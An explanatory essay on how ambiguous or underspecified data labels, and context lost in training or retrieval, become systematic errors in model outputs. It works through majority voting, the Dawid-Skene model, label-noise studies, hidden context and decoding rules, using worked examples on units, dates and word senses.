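# How label ambiguity in training data becomes systematic error in model outputs

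## What an ambiguous label is and how people read one

Machine-learning systems learn from data that people have labelled. A source label is any category, rating, caption, heading or value that comes with the data before a model receives it. For example, a shop's stock list might have a column headed "weight" that gives no unit and holds 340 for a jar of jam and 12 for a dumbbell. A shop assistant reads these as 340 grams and 12 kilograms because she knows roughly what jam and dumbbells weigh, and she probably does not notice that she has changed units. A program that receives only the numbers cannot choose a unit for each item, so it applies one reading to the whole column, probably the most common one in its training data. If that reading is grams, its weight for every dumbbell will be a thousand times too low.

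Missing units are common. Williams, Negreanu and colleagues point out in *Understanding and Inferring Units in Spreadsheets* that spreadsheet cells typically cannot carry a unit, and that users may not bother to supply one where they can. For each of 1,936 workbooks from the energy company Enron, they counted the cells whose units a person would have to supply before a program could work out the rest from the formulas. The mean was 102 and the median 16.

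Medical records mix units as well. *Tracking of obesity among 2‐ to 9‐year‐olds in an electronic heath record* uses a database with 33 million American records of children's weights and heights. About 90% of them were in US units, which the researchers converted to metric. If the units had been missing, a program that read every weight as pounds would have been right about 90% of the time. For the other 10%, it would have recorded less than half the child's true weight.

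### Four things that are easy to confuse

| Kind of label | Example | Where the trouble lies |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong label | A height in metres, typed into the weight field | The value is false, however one reads it |
| Ambiguous label | A file tagged "crane" | The bird and the machine both fit the word |
| Underspecified label | "Weight: 40" | The meaning is clear but the unit is missing |
| Human label variation | A joke that half of a careful panel marks "offensive" | Everyone understood the question, and they judge differently |

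The example of a wrong label is probably real. *A data quality assessment to inform hypertension surveillance* found women's weights ranging from 1.8 to 477 kilograms in Canadian primary-care records, and suggests that some of the smallest values may be heights in metres. Anyone who finds the patient's true weight can correct the entry.

Ambiguity and underspecification are harder to tell apart, and people conflate them in everyday speech. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ambiguity* (2011) separates them by counting meanings. "Bank" has two, while "aunt" has one that leaves open whether she is a mother's or a father's sister. *Do Pre-Trained Language Models Detect and Understand Semantic Underspecification?* (Wildenburg, Hanna and Pezzelle, 2024) treats underspecification as the broader notion. Every ambiguous sentence is also underspecified, because its reading depends on something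 outside it, but "Don't spend too much" has a single reading that leaves out how much is too much. Both create much the same difficulty for a program, because more than one answer fits the text. Fixing an ambiguous label requires choosing between senses, while fixing an underspecified one requires adding the missing detail.

Competent people can disagree about a label for valid reasons, though their disagreement can look just like error. *VariErr NLI* (Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues, 2024) separates the two in a task where annotators decide whether one sentence follows from another. The annotators explained each label they gave and then judged whether the explanations were valid, producing 7,732 judgements on 1,933 explanations for 500 items. A label with no valid explanation counts as an error, while different labels that each have a valid explanation count as human label variation, which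 persists when more people are asked. *Human Label Variation in Implicit Discourse Relation Recognition* (2026), which studies the unstated link between two pieces of text, such as cause or contrast, attributes 31% of the disagreements it analysed to inherent ambiguity and 11% to annotation error.

Researchers use these terms differently. Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026), in *Data Annotation as Measurement*, use "ambiguity" only when the instructions contain too little information to determine the answer, and "impossibility" when the data item does. By that definition, a bare 40 is a case of impossibility, because no instruction could restore the missing unit. *From Disagreement to Understanding* (2025) similarly distinguishes unclear content from unclear guidelines, and argues that better instructions can often fix unclear guidelines.

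### How people settle a label

Context is whatever people use to work out what a label means, and much of it lies outside the words. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example "I ordered filet mignon", which doesn't specify whether the meat is cooked or raw. People know without asking that the customer expects it cooked in a restaurant and raw at a butcher's.

People also use background knowledge to interpret labels. The spreadsheet heading "Credit Card Charges" contains no currency sign, but Williams and colleagues note that it strongly suggests money. Layout matters too. One researcher whom Harvey and colleagues interviewed was preparing websites' terms of service for paid annotators, who would judge how clear they were. Removing the formatting code would make the text easier to read, but it risked losing the bold type, font sizes and colours that help make such a document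 clear or unclear.

Purpose is perhaps the least visible kind of context. *The Perspectivist Paradigm Shift* (Fleisig, Blodgett and colleagues, 2024) recounts an experiment in which annotators judged either whether an outfit matched a description or whether it broke a dress code based on that description. For the same outfits, people were less willing to say that a rule had been broken than to say that the relevant features were present. The two tasks led annotators to consider different consequences, and a dataset that stores only their answers doesn't record which consequence they had in mind.

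Over 80% of common English words have several dictionary definitions, according to *Learning about the meanings of ambiguous words*, but readers seldom stop over them. Gullifer and Titone (2021), in *Bilingualism*, explain that many readers miss ambiguities because they already have a preferred reading. They make this point in a review without measuring it, but experiments on comprehension fit it. *Accent modulates access to word meaning* summarises research showing that people take the dominant meaning of an ambiguous word when the surrounding words are neutral, and may have to reinterpret it if later words favour the rarer meaning, as in "He noticed the bark from the old tree." The default reading is the one a person or a program chooses when the deciding context is missing, usually the most frequent one. People, unlike programs, usually go on to reach the context that settles the meaning.

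Readers can't record a choice they never noticed, and a form that takes only a number in a spreadsheet cell or a click on an annotation screen leaves little room to record one. The people who run annotation projects don't reliably record these choices either. Harvey and colleagues reviewed 132 publications and interviewed ten researchers from annotation teams, and found that many of the decisions that shape the labels go undocumented, some because the teams treat them as defaults.

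### What annotators get to see

Annotators often label text with less context than an ordinary reader has. Fleisig and colleagues observe that labelling tasks commonly provide very little, which amounts to assuming that context makes no difference to the answer. *A Taxonomy of Rater Disagreements* (2023) reports that some task templates for rating abusive comments list the permitted labels without explaining what they mean. Annotators then have to imagine the missing background, and they imagine it differently. In the study *Human Label Variation in Implicit Discourse Relation Recognition*, annotators labelled a fragment of a novel according to the story each of them supposed it came from.

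Many annotators want more information about the questions they are asked to label. *Incorporating Worker Perspectives into MTurk Annotation Practices for NLP* (Huang, Fleisig and Klein, 2023) surveyed workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and dropped 59 of the 207 responses as spam or incomplete. When workers were asked what would have helped with questions they found confusing, 69.1% chose the purpose of the question, 50.0% chose context and 34.9% chose the platform on which the annotations would be used. These are stated preferences from a small sample on one platform, and they do not show that the extra information would have improved the labels, but they suggest that annotators often know they are guessing.

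Teams usually check label quality by measuring how often annotators agree, but this can miss this ambiguity. Harvey and colleagues stress that people may agree because they have all misread an instruction in the same way. Several of their interviewees believed that some of their items were genuinely ambiguous but still had to produce one gold label for each, the single answer that a dataset treats as correct.

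### From labels to answers

During training, a model receives an input and assigns a probability to each possible answer. The training procedure then adjusts the model's parameters (the numbers that determine its behaviour) so that the recorded label gets a higher probability next time. Over many examples, the probabilities move towards the frequencies in the data. If nine in ten of the bare numbers under "weight" were pounds, a well-trained model gives pounds a probability of about 0.9 and kilograms about 0.1, which is a correct estimate given the data it received.

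Gala's *Imperfect and uncertain labels in computer vision* describes the typical pipeline as one that treats every label as fully correct and as the only valid answer. If a picture is labelled "lion", a model that gives "lion" a probability of 0.2 and "cat" 0.8 incurs the same penalty as one that gives "lion" 0.2 and "apple" 0.8, even though a cat is more like a lion than an apple is.

A decoding rule turns a model's probabilities into an answer. The simplest rule picks the most probable answer, so the model that gives "pounds" a probability of 0.9 always answers "pounds" and is right in 90% of cases. Another rule picks an answer at random in proportion to the probabilities. The model would then answer "kilograms" one time in ten, but regardless of whether "kilograms" was correct in that case, so its accuracy would fall to 82% (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). A designer who cares about accuracy therefore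 has reason to prefer the first rule. Large language models also compute probabilities and then apply a decoding rule, repeating both steps for each word or piece of a word.

The two rules make different kinds of error. Random error falls without pattern across cases and shrinks when someone combines independent judgements. Systematic error recurs in the same direction on the same kind of case, however often one asks. Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, borrow a model from survey research and psychological testing to separate the two in human labels. They write the label that annotator *i* gives to item *j* on occasion *t* as

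*Y*<sub>ijt</sub> = *μ*<sub>j</sub> + *β*<sub>j</sub> + *ρ*<sub>i</sub> + *σ*<sub>ijt</sub>

Here *μ* is the true label and the other three terms are errors. *β* is error caused by the item itself, as with "There is a bird in a cage that can talk", where "that can talk" could grammatically describe the cage. *ρ* is error caused by the annotator's consistent tendencies. For example, someone without medical training may mark a true claim about vitamin D as false every time. *σ* is error from a temporary lapse, such as when an annotator is tired or distracted but would answer correctly on another day.

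Averaging over many occasions removes *σ*. Averaging over many annotators also removes *ρ*, provided that their personal tendencies do not all lean the same way, but it leaves *β* because everyone labeled the same item. Categories can't really be added like quantities, so the equation is best read as a schematic, but it shows why a larger panel reduces some errors and not others.

A model that always answers "pounds" makes a systematic error on every weight in kilograms. Sampling its answers at random scatters the errors, but taking the majority of eleven samples makes them systematic again, because the majority is almost always "pounds".

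### Labels in training and labels in retrieval

So far we have discussed how labels affect a model during training. A system can also encounter a label much later, when it retrieves a page to answer a question and passes part of that page to the model. Liu and Roth (2025) make a related distinction in *Conflicts in Texts*, their survey of conflicting information. Conflicts in web text and human annotations occur mainly in the training data, while others arise when the model is used, such as when it has learned that one person is chief executive of Amazon Web Services and a retrieved page names another.

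An ambiguous label can be easier to fix when the system retrieves it than when the model learned from it in training. A label seen in training has already changed the model's parameters, and the model can't go back to the source to check what the label meant. When a label is retrieved, the context that settles its meaning may still be in the document, a few lines above the retrieved passage, and an engineer can recover it without retraining the model.

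The context needed to read a label is often lost when data is converted or copied. *ParseBench-2* (2026) describes how software that converts documents into text can turn "450 W" into "450" or leave a column of units blank. Copying and pasting a table loses the merged cells, indentation and spacing that tie headings to values, as *TEN* (2025) notes. Models can also miss context that is still on the page. *TALENT* (2025) shows models that read tables as images overlooking "(In millions)" in a header and giving answers wrong by several orders of magnitude. In company databases, the context may never have been recorded. According to *Metadata Reconstruction from Values Alone* (2026), a model working with cryptic column names can pick the wrong column and return a plausible answer with no sign of the error.

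*Beyond Top-K* (Tamang, Vyas and Hazarika, 2026) measured how often figures are separated from their units in a single document, the 780-page accounts of the Indian state of Gujarat. The figures are in lakh (hundreds of thousands) or crore (tens of millions), and the line that gives the unit is a median of 13 lines above the figure, and in one case 143. Retrieval systems commonly split a document into chunks before anyone asks a question. With 800-character chunks, 67.4% of the chunks containing table figures did not include a unit, so someone reading only the chunk could misread a figure by a factor of 100.

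A splitter that copies the governing header into each chunk fixes much of this. At 2,000 characters, it cut the share of chunks without a unit from 18.0% to 0.3%. But between 27% and 30% of the chunks still lacked the financial year at every size the researchers tried, because the accounts give the year once for a table that runs over many pages.

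## The view that ambiguity is noise and averages out

People who build datasets often treat label ambiguity as noise. On this view, an annotator sometimes picks the wrong reading of a vague item, just as a tired annotator sometimes clicks the wrong button, and both kinds of mistake will average out with enough votes or enough data. Beigman and Beigman Klebanov (2009), in *Learning with Annotation Noise*, describe this as the usual, often tacit, assumption in computational linguistics, but argue against it. The case for the assumption is still strong, and part of it can be proved.

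### Combining votes

Suppose that five annotators choose between two labels for the same item. Each is right 70% of the time, and one annotator's mistake makes another's no more likely. The majority is right whenever at least three of the five are. Sheng, Provost and Ipeirotis (2008), in *Get Another Label?*, give the probability *q* that the majority is right for any odd number of annotators, 2*N* + 1, who all have accuracy *p*:

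*q* = Σ<sub>i = 0 to N</sub> C(2*N* + 1, *i*) · *p*<sup>2N+1−i</sup> · (1 − *p*)<sup>i</sup>

Here *i* is the number of wrong votes, and C(2*N* + 1, *i*) is the number of ways to choose who casts them. If five annotators are each right 70% of the time, the chance of no wrong votes is 16.8%, of one wrong vote 36.0%, and of two 30.9%, so the majority is right 83.7% of the time. The majority is right 92.2% of the time with eleven annotators and 98.3% with twenty-five.

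Cleaner labels can also produce better models. Sheng and colleagues flipped labels at random in 12 datasets to imitate error-prone annotators, then trained classifiers on the results. They found that buying a second or third label for an old item was sometimes a better use of money than labelling a new one. *Don’t Label Twice* instead recommends buying one label each for as many items as possible when the goal is to find the better of two classifiers on a fixed budget. Both recommendations rely on errors cancelling, within an item in the first case and across items in the second. The proof in *Don’t Label Twice* has exceptions, including label noise that systematically favours the worse classifier, which the paper regards as unusual.

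A simple majority works less well when annotators differ in skill. If three annotators are right 65%, 70% and 75% of the time, their majority is right 78.5% of the time, which is better than the best of them. If they are right 60%, 70% and 80% of the time, their majority is right 78.8% of the time, which is slightly worse than the best annotator alone. But the people running a project rarely know which annotator is best, because finding out requires the true labels.

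### The Dawid-Skene model

Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, met this problem in medicine, where several doctors may record different answers from the same patient and nobody knows the true one. Their method estimates the doctors' error rates and the true answers together:

1. Guess the true label of each item, for example by majority vote.
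2. Treat the guesses as correct, and count how often each annotator gives each label to items of each category. These are the annotator's confusion rates. Count how common each category is as well.
3. Use the confusion rates and Bayes's rule to work out the probability of each possible true label for each item.
4. Put those probabilities in place of the guesses, and repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers settle.

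The method works without an answer key because annotators label many of the same items. An annotator who often disagrees with the others gets a high estimated error rate, and their votes count for less.

*The Benefits of a Model of Annotation* (Passonneau and Carpenter, 2014) gives an example in which the model overturns a majority vote. Three annotators label an item A, A and B. Category A makes up 20% of all items and B the other 80%.

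| Annotator | Calls a true A "A" | Calls a true B "A" | Vote on this item |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 75% | 40% | A |
| Second | 65% | 30% | A |
| Third | 90% | 20% | B |

If the item is really an A, the three votes have a joint weight of 0.2 × 0.75 × 0.65 × 0.10 = 0.00975. If it is really a B, the weight is 0.8 × 0.40 × 0.30 × 0.80 = 0.0768. The model therefore gives B a probability of 89%. This is partly because B is the more common category, but B would still lead with 66% if the two were equally common, because the first two annotators so often call a B an A. Consistent mistakes do no harm here, since an annotator who always swaps the two labels gives the model as much information as one who is always right.

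Passonneau and Carpenter then tried the model on word senses. They used 45 words, with about 1,000 sentences for each. Mechanical Turk workers gave each sentence up to 25 labels, choosing among the senses listed in the dictionary database WordNet. Trained annotators had agreed poorly on many of these words. For 42 of the 45, the model gave 80% of its inferred labels a probability above 0.99. The crowd labels cost $0.33 per sentence, compared with $0.70 for the trained annotators.

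### Training on mislabelled data

The averaging can also happen inside the model. If labeling errors are scattered, a classifier that sees one label per item can learn the usual label from many similar items, and the wrong labels will have little effect.

*Deep Learning is Provably Robust to Symmetric Label Noise* (Priebe, Huang and colleagues, 2022) proves that certain deep networks trained on partly wrong labels approach the best accuracy any classifier could reach as the data grow without limit. The proof assumes symmetric noise, meaning that a wrong label is equally likely to be any of the other classes. With *K* classes, the result holds if the share of wrong labels is below (*K* − 1)/*K*, the point at which the correct label stops being the most common. For example, with ten classes and 89% of labels wrong, the correct label still has 11% and each of the other nine has 9.9%.

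Experiments had come close to this limit five years earlier. In *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise*, Rolnick, Veit and colleagues (2017) kept a fixed set of correctly labelled images and added increasing numbers of randomly labelled ones. On MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, they added up to 100 random labels for each correct one. A random label is right one time in ten by chance, so about 11 labels in every 101 were correct. A small convolutional network trained on this mixture still classified 91% of clean test images correctly. On CIFAR-10, which has ten classes of small photographs, a larger network exceeded 85% with ten random labels per correct one. On ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, a network reached 70% with five random labels per correct one, counting an answer as right if the true class was among its top five guesses.

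Rolnick and colleagues suggest that the random labels push the network's parameters in directions that roughly cancel, while the correct ones all push the same way. In line with this, networks coped better with noise when each training step averaged over more examples. They also needed more correct labels as the noise grew. Reaching 90% accuracy on MNIST took about 2,000 correct labels when there were ten random labels for each correct one, and 10,000 when there were fifty. Accuracy also held up when the researchers skewed the wrong labels towards one class, until that class was almost as common as the correct one.

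Two features of the design made the task easier than it would be with real annotators. The noise never replaced a correct label, so the network always had the same clean examples to learn from. And the chance of a wrong label could depend on the true class but not on the image, so a smudged 7 was no more likely to be labelled a 1 than a clear 7. Gala, summarising later research, calls uniform noise generally less harmful than other kinds and the least realistic, since in practice some items are mislabelled more often than others. Later studies also found that networks seem to learn the correct patterns before they fit the mislabelled examples, and that starting from an already trained network helps a good deal.

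### When most annotators take the wrong reading

All of these results require the correct label to be the most common one, or at least require that the rest of the data can expose annotators' errors. Missing context can undermine both conditions. Suppose a forum comment reads "Great, another update", and the thread above it makes clear that the writer is complaining. Annotators who see only the comment must label it positive or negative, and each has a 40% chance of choosing negative. Even if they work carefully and independently, the same formula gives a majority of five a 31.7% chance of being right.

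| Number of annotators | Each right 70% of the time | Each right 40% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70.0% | 40.0% |
| 5 | 83.7% | 31.7% |
| 11 | 92.2% | 24.7% |
| 25 | 98.3% | 15.4% |

Sheng and colleagues acknowledge that adding annotators lowers label quality when the annotators are less than 50% accurate. They also state that they assume each annotator is equally accurate on every item. For ambiguous labels, this seems to me more doubtful than assuming accuracy above 50%.

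If half the items in a dataset are so clear that everyone labels them correctly, and the other half resemble the forum comment, the average annotator is right 70% of the time, as in the favourable example. But here majority voting lowers accuracy, to 65.9% with five annotators and 57.7% with twenty-five. Someone who knows only the average accuracy therefore cannot tell whether more votes will help or hurt.

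The Dawid-Skene model does not solve this problem. On a two-label task, annotators who are all right 40% of the time produce the same pattern of votes as annotators who are all right 60% of the time when the correct labels are reversed, so the votes alone cannot distinguish the two cases. When a dataset mixes clear and ambiguous items, the model learns from the clear ones that the annotators are reliable, and it applies that estimate to the ambiguous ones. If it estimates that each of five annotators is right 90% of the time, with both labels equally common, and four of them label the forum comment as praise, it puts the odds of praise at 729 to 1.

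Passonneau and Carpenter acknowledge that hard items can produce shared errors. In one project to mark names in text, annotators tended to miss the same difficult names, which raised their measured agreement. A subtler case appears in their word-sense data for the verb "meet". The trained annotator chose the sense "fill or meet a want or need" in 19% of the sentences where most Mechanical Turk workers' votes went to "satisfy a condition or restriction". WordNet 3.1 later dropped the sense that the workers preferred. More votes would have made the workers' preference more certain without showing that the two senses were worth separating.

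Carpenter returned to the problem ten years later. In *Crowdsourcing with Difficulty*, Han, Adıgüzel and Carpenter (2024) argue that the Dawid-Skene model fails to reproduce the distribution of real ratings, and they add a term for the difficulty of each item. This term can explain a split vote over the forum comment and may lower the model's confidence, but it cannot supply the comment's missing thread.

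### Hard cases that spoil easy ones

Beigman and Beigman Klebanov showed that ambiguous items in training data can also cause errors on unambiguous ones. They divide items into easy ones, which all annotators label alike, and hard ones, for which each annotator in effect flips a coin. They ask how many easy items a classifier will get wrong because its training data included hard ones.

Whether ambiguity averages out depends on how the classifier learns. A classifier that finds the straight boundary with the fewest training mistakes is fairly safe, because the worst-case damage shrinks in proportion to 1/√*N*, where *N* is the number of items. With 10,000 items, 15% of them hard, it might misclassify about 1% of the easy ones. But finding that boundary takes too much computation on large datasets, so language researchers often used substitutes such as the voted perceptron.

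A perceptron moves its boundary only when it misclassifies a training item. Suppose that all the hard items lie far out on the positive side. Those that the coin flip labelled positive are already on the correct side, so they don't move the boundary. Those labelled negative move it towards them, past some easy positive items. Errors on these easy items move it back, but new hard items keep arriving, and in the paper's simplified version of the algorithm the boundary is out of place at least two-thirds of the time. The voted perceptron predicts by a vote among all the boundaries it has held, so it misclassifies the easy items that the boundary moved past. More data bring more hard items at the same rate, so the share of errors never falls to zero. Although the coin flips are random, the error is systematic because the hard items all lie on one side.

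This is a theoretical worst case. The proof places the hard items where they do the most harm, and it concerns an algorithm very different from today's large networks. *Some Empirical Evidence for Annotation Noise in a Benchmarked Dataset* (2010) later gave quantitative evidence that such noise exists in a real dataset, which makes the premise more plausible but does not measure the harm. Liu and Roth cite 2024 research in which models trained on single gold labels did poorly on items that annotators disagreed about. This is evidence of harm on the hard items themselves, and the evidence that the harm spreads to easy items is weaker.

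### Larger models and patterned errors

Rolnick and colleagues found that larger networks withstood random noise better than smaller ones. Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, found nearly the opposite for real annotation errors. They used an algorithm to flag suspicious labels in ImageNet's validation images and asked five crowd workers to check each one. For 1,428 images, a majority of the workers preferred a different label. The researchers then scored 34 existing classifiers on those images against both the original wrong labels and the corrected ones.

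| Classifier | Matches the wrong label | Matches the corrected label | Rank on wrong labels | Rank on corrected labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NASNet-large | 19.6% | 66.3% | 1 | 29 |
| ResNet-18 | 6.5% | 82.4% | 34 | 1 |
| ResNet-50 (PyTorch version) | 13.5% | 73.7% | 20 | 2 |
| ResNet-50 (Keras version) | 14.9% | 66.8% | 9 | 28 |
| SqueezeNet 1.0 | 9.7% | 63.7% | 32 | 32 |

NASNet-large, a much bigger network than ResNet-18, reproduced the wrong label three times as often. It had not trained on these images, so it could not have memorised their labels. Northcutt and colleagues suggest that high-capacity models fit all patterns in the data more closely, including patterns in the mistakes. This would also explain the 2017 result, since uniformly random errors contain no pattern to fit.

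Capacity cannot fully explain the reversal, however. The two versions of ResNet-50 have the same design but finish 26 places apart on the corrected labels, while SqueezeNet, a very small network, does badly on both the original and corrected labels. The replacement labels may also have favoured networks similar to ResNet-50, because workers could only approve an alternative that a ResNet-50 had proposed. The reversal disappears when a classifier gets credit for having the right label among its first five guesses. Northcutt and colleagues leave the cause open. The models may have learned errors from their training labels, or their designers may have tuned them against flawed validation labels.

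Later researchers have suspected problems more than they have measured them. Gala quotes a 2024 re-annotation of COCO, a dataset of objects outlined in photographs, as suggesting that progress on COCO had stalled because models were fitting the dataset's peculiarities.

### How much label error is random

Han and colleagues describe gold labels as often biased and almost always noisy. Large annotation projects almost certainly contain misclicks and lapses of attention, but their share of all label error is much less clear. Northcutt and colleagues judged the errors they found to be mainly systematic, and Liu and Roth cite a study that reached a similar view of disagreements over whether one sentence follows from another. Of the 2,916 ImageNet labels that failed the workers' check, about half had a single replacement that most workers accepted. For the others, the workers split, accepted both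 labels or rejected both. More votes might settle some of the splits, but a photograph that shows two objects has no single correct label to find by voting.

The view is right about slips on clear items, and a majority vote among a few annotators corrects most of them. If annotators independently mislabel 5% of such items, a majority vote of three mislabels only 0.7%.

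## The view that missing context turns ambiguity into a fixed error

A model can also learn a systematic error from data in which every label is correct. Suppose a company trains a program to convert the dates on invoices into calendar days, and one invoice is dated "04/05/2026". The date is 4 May if a British firm sent the invoice and 5 April if an American firm did. The annotators could see each sender's address and labelled every invoice correctly, but the program receives only the ten characters of the date. If 60% of the sources write the day first, those ten characters are labelled "4 May" 60% of the time and "5 April" the other 40%.

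Extra annotators would not help here, because they would all read the same address and give the same answer. The sender's address is hidden context, which is information that influenced a person's label but does not reach the model that learns from it. On this view, the hidden context causes the error, and how careful the annotators were has little to do with it.

### From a mixture to a single answer

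Let *x* be the input, *y* the label and *z* the hidden context. The probability of a label given the input alone is

*P*(*y* | *x*) = Σ<sub>z</sub> *P*(*y* | *x*, *z*) · *P*(*z* | *x*)

The first factor is the probability of the label given the context. For the invoice it is either 1 or 0, since each format allows only one date. The second factor is how common each context is among inputs that look like this one. The probability of "4 May" is therefore 1 × 0.6 + 0 × 0.4 = 0.6. Each sender knew which date they meant, so the uncertainty appears only when someone mixes the two groups of invoices and removes the addresses.

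Training moves the model towards this mixture. The usual penalty, called cross-entropy, is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the recorded label. If the model gives "4 May" a probability of *q*, its average penalty is

−0.6 ln *q* − 0.4 ln(1 − *q*)

This loss is lowest at *q* = 0.6, where it equals 0.673. It rises to 0.693 at *q* = 0.5 and to 0.984 at *q* = 0.9, so training discourages the model from being too sure of the more likely reading. *I Predict Therefore I Am* (2025) applies the same reasoning to models that predict the next word. With enough data, a flexible enough model and successful optimisation, the model's probabilities should converge to a sum of this kind over the hidden concepts behind the text. *Generalization Bounds for Transformer-Based Next-Token Prediction in a Language Model* (2026) similarly assumes that each document comes from a hidden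 context that affects which words follow which.

The fixed error comes from the decoding rule. A rule that always picks the most probable answer turns a 60/40 split into 100/0. For 1,000 invoices with this date, 600 of them day-first and 400 month-first, the two rules from the first section give these results:

| Decoding rule | Day-first invoices wrong | Month-first invoices wrong | All invoices wrong |
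|---|---|---|---|
| Sample in proportion to the probabilities | 240 (40%) | 240 (60%) | 480 (48%) |
| Always pick the likelier reading | 0 (0%) | 400 (100%) | 400 (40%) |

Always picking the likelier reading lowers the overall error rate by eight percentage points, but only firms that write the day first benefit. For firms that write the month first, the error rate on these invoices rises from 60% to 100%.

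The errors also become harder to notice. Under sampling, two runs on the same invoice disagree 48% of the time, which might prompt somebody to check, but under the other rule they always agree.

More training data of the same kind would make the model more likely to learn the default reading. With only five examples of the ambiguous date, there is a 31.7% chance that most are month-first, in which case the model learns the opposite default. With thousands of examples, that chance is negligible.

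The 40% average would matter little to an American firm that used this program. For 132 of the 365 days in an ordinary year, swapping the day and month gives a different valid date. If the firm's dates were spread evenly over the year, the program would misread 36% of them, always by swapping the day and month.

Picking the likelier reading is also a poor policy when one mistake costs more than the other. Suppose the date is a payment deadline. If the deadline is 5 April and the customer reads it as 4 May, they pay a month late and owe a £50 fee. If it is 4 May and they read it as 5 April, they pay early and lose £1 in interest. Answering "4 May" then costs £20 on average (0.4 × £50), while answering "5 April" costs £0.60 (0.6 × £1). The less likely reading is the better answer, and calling the sender may be better still. But a customer who sees only "4 May" can't make this calculation.

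### When the rest of the input reveals the context

The input often contains other clues to the date format, which the 60/40 split assumes are absent. For example, "25/12/2026" must be day-first because there is no twenty-fifth month. About 61% of single dates can be read only one way like this, and five dates from one sender will include at least one such date 99% of the time. A model can therefore usually work out the format from the whole column, but often can't from a single cell.

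Weaker hints reduce the error but can also move it to different people. Suppose that 90% of the month-first invoices and 20% of the day-first ones are in dollars, and the model now sees the currency. Out of every 100 ambiguous invoices, 36 are month-first and in dollars, and 12 are day-first and in dollars. The model should therefore read dollar invoices as month-first and the rest as day-first. Its overall error falls from 40% to 16%. But it now misreads every ambiguous invoice from an Australian firm that writes the day first and charges in dollars, whereas before it read them all correctly.

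Higuchi, Nishikawa and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?*, tested what happens when a model is given the hidden context during training but not when it is used. They created 32 related grammars and generated strings of symbols from them. Up to five codes before a string could identify the grammar that produced it. They trained one model without the codes and others with the codes on half of their training strings.

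The models trained with codes predicted the next symbol much better than the model trained without them when the test strings also carried codes, but no better when the test strings had none. On this measure, supplying context in training helped only if the context was also present during use.

A second test showed that it could do harm. Higuchi and colleagues gave each model the beginning of a string without codes, let the model finish it, and checked whether the whole string was grammatical.

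| Symbols in the prompt | No codes in training | Three codes in training | Five codes in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 81.0% | 7.2% | 0.0% |
| 10 | 83.4% | 88.4% | 74.0% |
| 25 | 81.6% | 87.8% | 83.0% |
| 50 | 83.4% | 85.6% | 82.4% |

Given only five symbols, the models trained with three or five codes almost always failed. Higuchi and colleagues also trained simple classifiers to identify the grammar from each model's internal activity. At five symbols, the classifiers did about as well as chance on these two models. By 50 symbols, most of the gap between these models and the one trained without codes had closed. This is probably because a model that can often read the context from a code learns less about inferring it from short stretches of text.

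For the invoices, this suggests that adding the sender's country to the training data could backfire if customers later submit dates without it. The evidence comes from small models and artificial languages, though, and results on real text look more favourable. Higuchi and colleagues cite research that put web addresses in front of training pages. This improved performance on several tasks even though the model was used without the addresses, but did not improve average next-word prediction.

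### Whether a model could report the split

One objection is that the model has made no mistake. It has learned that the date is 4 May with 60% probability, which is true given what it received. The fixed error would disappear if the program printed both dates with their probabilities, or prompted the user for the sender's name.

*The JEPA Paradox in Language* (2026) supports the first part of this objection. Language models predict a distribution, so several valid continuations can each keep some probability. The paper contrasts them with models that must output a single point and are penalized by its squared distance from the right one. Those models do best by predicting the average. For the invoice, the weighted average of 4 May and 5 April is about 22 April, a date that nobody wrote. A language model can avoid this error. Higuchi and colleagues also found that their models' confidence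 closely matched their accuracy, whether or not they had trained with codes.

The derivation shows only that a decoding rule eliminates the minority reading, not that training does, and a designer can change the decoding rule. How much the objection matters in practice depends on whether real models learn the split between readings accurately and whether their outputs convey it to users.

### Learning a spread-out distribution

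*Language models suffer from a curse of ambiguity* (Zucchet, Lee and Linderman, 2026) shows that accurate probabilities get harder to learn as they spread over more options. The paper uses "ambiguity" to mean this spread, whether or not the meaning of the text is unclear. "The cat sat on the" is ambiguous in this sense because "mat", "floor" and "couch" could all come next, even though its meaning is clear.

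Their theory concerns a model's last layer, which converts a list of *h* numbers summarising the text so far into probabilities for *d* possible tokens (words or pieces of words). They assume that *k* of these tokens are equally likely to come next and the others are impossible. The number of contexts the layer can store is then roughly proportional to *hd*/*k*, so a context with ten possible continuations takes up about ten times as much capacity as a context with one. To represent every possible set of *k* tokens exactly, the list must also contain at least 2*k* numbers.

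Training takes longer too. After *t* steps, late in training, the gap between the model's distribution and the true one is about

*k*(*d* − *k*) / (*td*)

When *k* is much smaller than *d*, this is close to *k*/*t*, so the model needs about ten times as many steps to reach the same accuracy on a context with ten continuations as on a context with one. The formula assumes that the model trains on the true probabilities. Real training text supplies only one next token at a time, which adds noise and leaves an error proportional to (*k* − 1)/4*k*. That error is zero for one continuation and half its maximum for two.

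Zucchet and colleagues then trained a small language model on artificial text in which the next word depended only on the previous two. Among word pairs that were equally common in the training data, the model's predictions were worst after those with the most possible next words. They found the same pattern in OLMo-2 1B, a billion-parameter model, when they compared its predictions with those of a version thirteen times larger. This comparison is rougher because the larger model's probabilities are only estimates.

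These results give limited support to the missing-context view. An ambiguous date is a mild case by this measure because it has only two likely readings. The small model's errors were also in a different direction from the one the view requires. It gave some probability to words that should have had none, which made its distributions too flat. In the date example, this kind of error might give a little probability to 4 June, but "4 May" would still be the most likely and the decoding rule would still choose it. The paper gives more reason to doubt that a model's probabilities will be accurate when a label has dozens of possible readings or is rare in the training data. The errors are smaller in larger models, though Zucchet and colleagues expect some error to remain at any size.

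Noise in training may matter more when two readings are almost equally common. It separates scores that should be tied, so one reading can end up slightly ahead by accident. A program that always picks the highest-scoring reading would then repeat the accident in every answer, and its default would not be the most frequent reading.

### Readings that never reach the user

A model can list only the readings it has learned. *What Is a Clarification?* (Tang, Tomov and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with the question "Who voiced the snake in the Jungle Book?" The answer is Sterling Holloway for the 1967 film and Scarlett Johansson for the 2016 one. A model that has learned about only the later film has no second answer to report, so the error is fixed before decoding, and the model will answer "Scarlett Johansson" under either decoding rule.

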